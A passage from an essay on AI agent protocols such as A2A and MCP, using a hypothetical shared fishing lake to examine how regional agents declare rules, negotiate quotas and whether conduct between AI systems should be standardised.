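2. A sends a message with its survey results. It plans to take 15 fish, and it asks how many B will take and by what rule.
3. B opens a task. It needs to know whether A's survey counted young fish, so it sets the status to "input required" and asks. A answers.
4. B returns an artifact stating that it will take 25 fish, because it treats the agreed quota as a fixed entitlement. It marks the task as completed.

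Because of the exchange, A has B's rule before any boat leaves port, which prevents the misprediction that emptied the lake in the earlier version of this story. The two can now keep the stock at 80.

A still aims to let the lake refill, so it asks B to take only 15. B sets the status of this new task to "rejected". A can repeat the request, but the protocol has no form for a counter-offer, no deadline for an answer and no catch limit that applies in the meantime. It is designed for one agent to ask and the other to do the work or decline. "Completed" means that B has finished the task, and there is no status for an agreement between the two agents.

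Suppose B does promise to take 20. An ordinary message containing the promise may not stay in the task's history, and the specification warns against relying on messages for critical information, so an artifact would be safer. The signature on B's card shows that the card comes from B's region, but not that the ministry has allowed B to give up five fish. The protocol lets a task pause until somebody authorises the next step, so B could wait for its ministry's approval before promising anything, provided that the ministry had set it up to do so.

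If B then lands 24 fish, A can't complain within the completed task, because it accepts no more messages. A can open a new task to complain, but B can reject that one too.

The regions could write some of the missing parts themselves. A2A allows extensions, which are extra fields and rules that agents list on their cards, and an agent can require any agent that deals with it to support a particular extension. A lake extension could have fields for the stock, the planned catch, the rule behind it and the name of an arbiter. The regions should make it compulsory, because an agent that doesn't support the requested version of an optional extension is supposed to ignore it and carry on. A could then declare its rule and wrongly assume that B had taken it into account.

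An extension could record the regions' agreement but couldn't produce one. It would also do little to support the safe improvements that DiGiovanni and colleagues worked out, which need programs that can read each other's code. A2A lets agents work together without showing each other their plans, memory or tools. Companies have good reasons to want this secrecy, but it means A has to judge B by what B announces and catches.

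### Whether to standardise conduct

One argument for an international standard that goes further and covers how AI systems behave towards each other is that common rules of conduct already prevent collisions in aviation and interference in radio. A standard would also save each pair of neighbours from inventing its own extension. Without one, systems still act on somebody's norms. Even the Chinese models that Haslett and colleagues tested leaned towards American answers. A region that gives its system no rule of fairness will probably get whatever the developer's training produces.

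The main objection is that such a standard would impose one party's values on everybody else. Adopting a formula for fair shares means choosing one of many Pareto-optimal divisions, and if Krasner is right, powerful states would make that choice. Governments are open about their interest in standards. NIST's initiative lists American leadership in international standards bodies among its aims, and China promoted WAPI partly to reduce its reliance on foreign technology. The Agentic AI Foundation's members are mostly companies, and the people who fish the lake aren't represented in it.

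General wording avoids the objection but loses most of the benefit. Both regions could sign a standard requiring "sustainable" fishing and still claim 30 fish each.

The strength of the objection depends on what the standard would specify. The objection seems decisive against a worldwide formula for dividing fish or water. A standard way for a system to declare its own rule would impose much less, since B could declare its fixed entitlement and A could declare its goal of letting the stock recover.

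MCP's designers have already debated whether such declarations are useful. According to a blog post from Model Context Protocol (2026), Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what an agent could do with a label it can't trust, since a tool marked as read-only may still delete files. The designers decided to call every label a hint, which agents must distrust unless they trust its source. They now suggest asking whether a new label would change what its reader does, whether it is useful without trust, and whether it is really a contract, which needs enforcement by other means.

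A declared fishing rule does fairly well on these questions. It would change A's plans, because A would expect B to take 25 fish instead of 15. It also needs less trust than a label on a tool. A false label about deleting files can do all its damage at once, while independent landing records would expose a false fishing rule within a season or two. But with a big enough lie, B could empty the lake in that time, so the catch limit itself would have to be a contract, backed by landing records and penalties.

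Declarations are not completely neutral either. If the standard offers a list of rules to choose from, whoever writes the list limits which claims a region can declare. A region whose villages have looked after the spawning grounds for generations may find "population" and "past catch" on the list, but nothing that describes its own claim. Free text would solve this, but two systems could then understand the same words differently again. A public declaration can also help a stubborn region, because if B declares that it accepts only division by past use, a norm-adaptive neighbour will give way.

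After declaring a rule and before fixing the shares, regions need a procedure that sets who arbitrates, how long talks may last and how much each fleet may catch in the meantime. Regions that disagree about fairness may still accept a common procedure, especially if neither knows which of them will benefit from it in the next dispute. But a temporary limit of 20 fish each is still a bigger sacrifice for a region that claims 30 than for one that claims 20. An international standard could therefore define the fields for an arbiter, a deadline and a temporary limit, and leave each group of neighbours to fill them in.

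Two neighbouring regions could write a lake extension now, without waiting for a worldwide committee, and others could copy it if it worked. But the first version might spread because it was first, along with whichever temporary limit those two regions happened to choose.
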